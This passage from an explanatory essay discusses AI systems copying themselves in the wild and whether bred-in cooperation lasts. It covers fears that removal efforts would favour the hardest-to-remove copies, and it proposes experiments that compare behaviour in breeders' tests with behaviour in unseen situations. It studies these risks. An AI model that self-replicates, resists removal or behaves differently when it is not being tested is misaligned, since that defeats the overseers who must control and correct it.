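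Both sides want to prevent AI systems from copying themselves in the wild. Boudry supports a ban but thinks such copying will probably happen someday, through accident or malice. Müller and colleagues fear that attempts to remove these systems would favour the ones that were hardest to remove, as Levy feared about Ray's first plan. Boudry expects a long contest in which obedient AI systems help to hunt down feral ones, and he compares it to the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never led to catastrophe. But in his paper with Friederich, he makes nearly the same point as Ray did in 1995, that most computer viruses do not evolve, so their record is a poor guide to opponents that do.

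### Measuring whether friendliness lasts

Researchers could test part of this question directly. They could breed self-copying programs to cooperate, measure how many fewer copies the programs make as a result, and then stop selecting for cooperation in one population while continuing in another for comparison. If cooperation declined about as fast as the loss in copies predicts, de Garis's fear would be justified for programs of that kind. If cooperation lasted much longer, it might have become tied to something else the programs need, which would support Ray's case for breeding.

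The experiment would have to be long. If friendliness carries a reproductive disadvantage of 1 per cent, the friendly share is still above 97 per cent after 100 generations, so a short run would look reassuring even if friendliness were declining. The result would also depend on how thoroughly the breeders had removed unfriendly variants. If none remained, the decline could not begin until a mutation produced a new one. One reader of Boudry's essay expected something similar of feral AI, because feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them.

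A second experiment would keep selecting for cooperation while the programs became more capable. At each stage, researchers would compare the programs' behaviour in the breeders' test with their behaviour in situations the breeders had never used. If the difference grew with ability, it would support Müller and colleagues, and if it stayed small, it would support Boudry. Developers could make the same comparison for successive versions of an AI system, but they would have to repeat it for each more capable version, because good behaviour at one level of ability doesn't guarantee it at the next.
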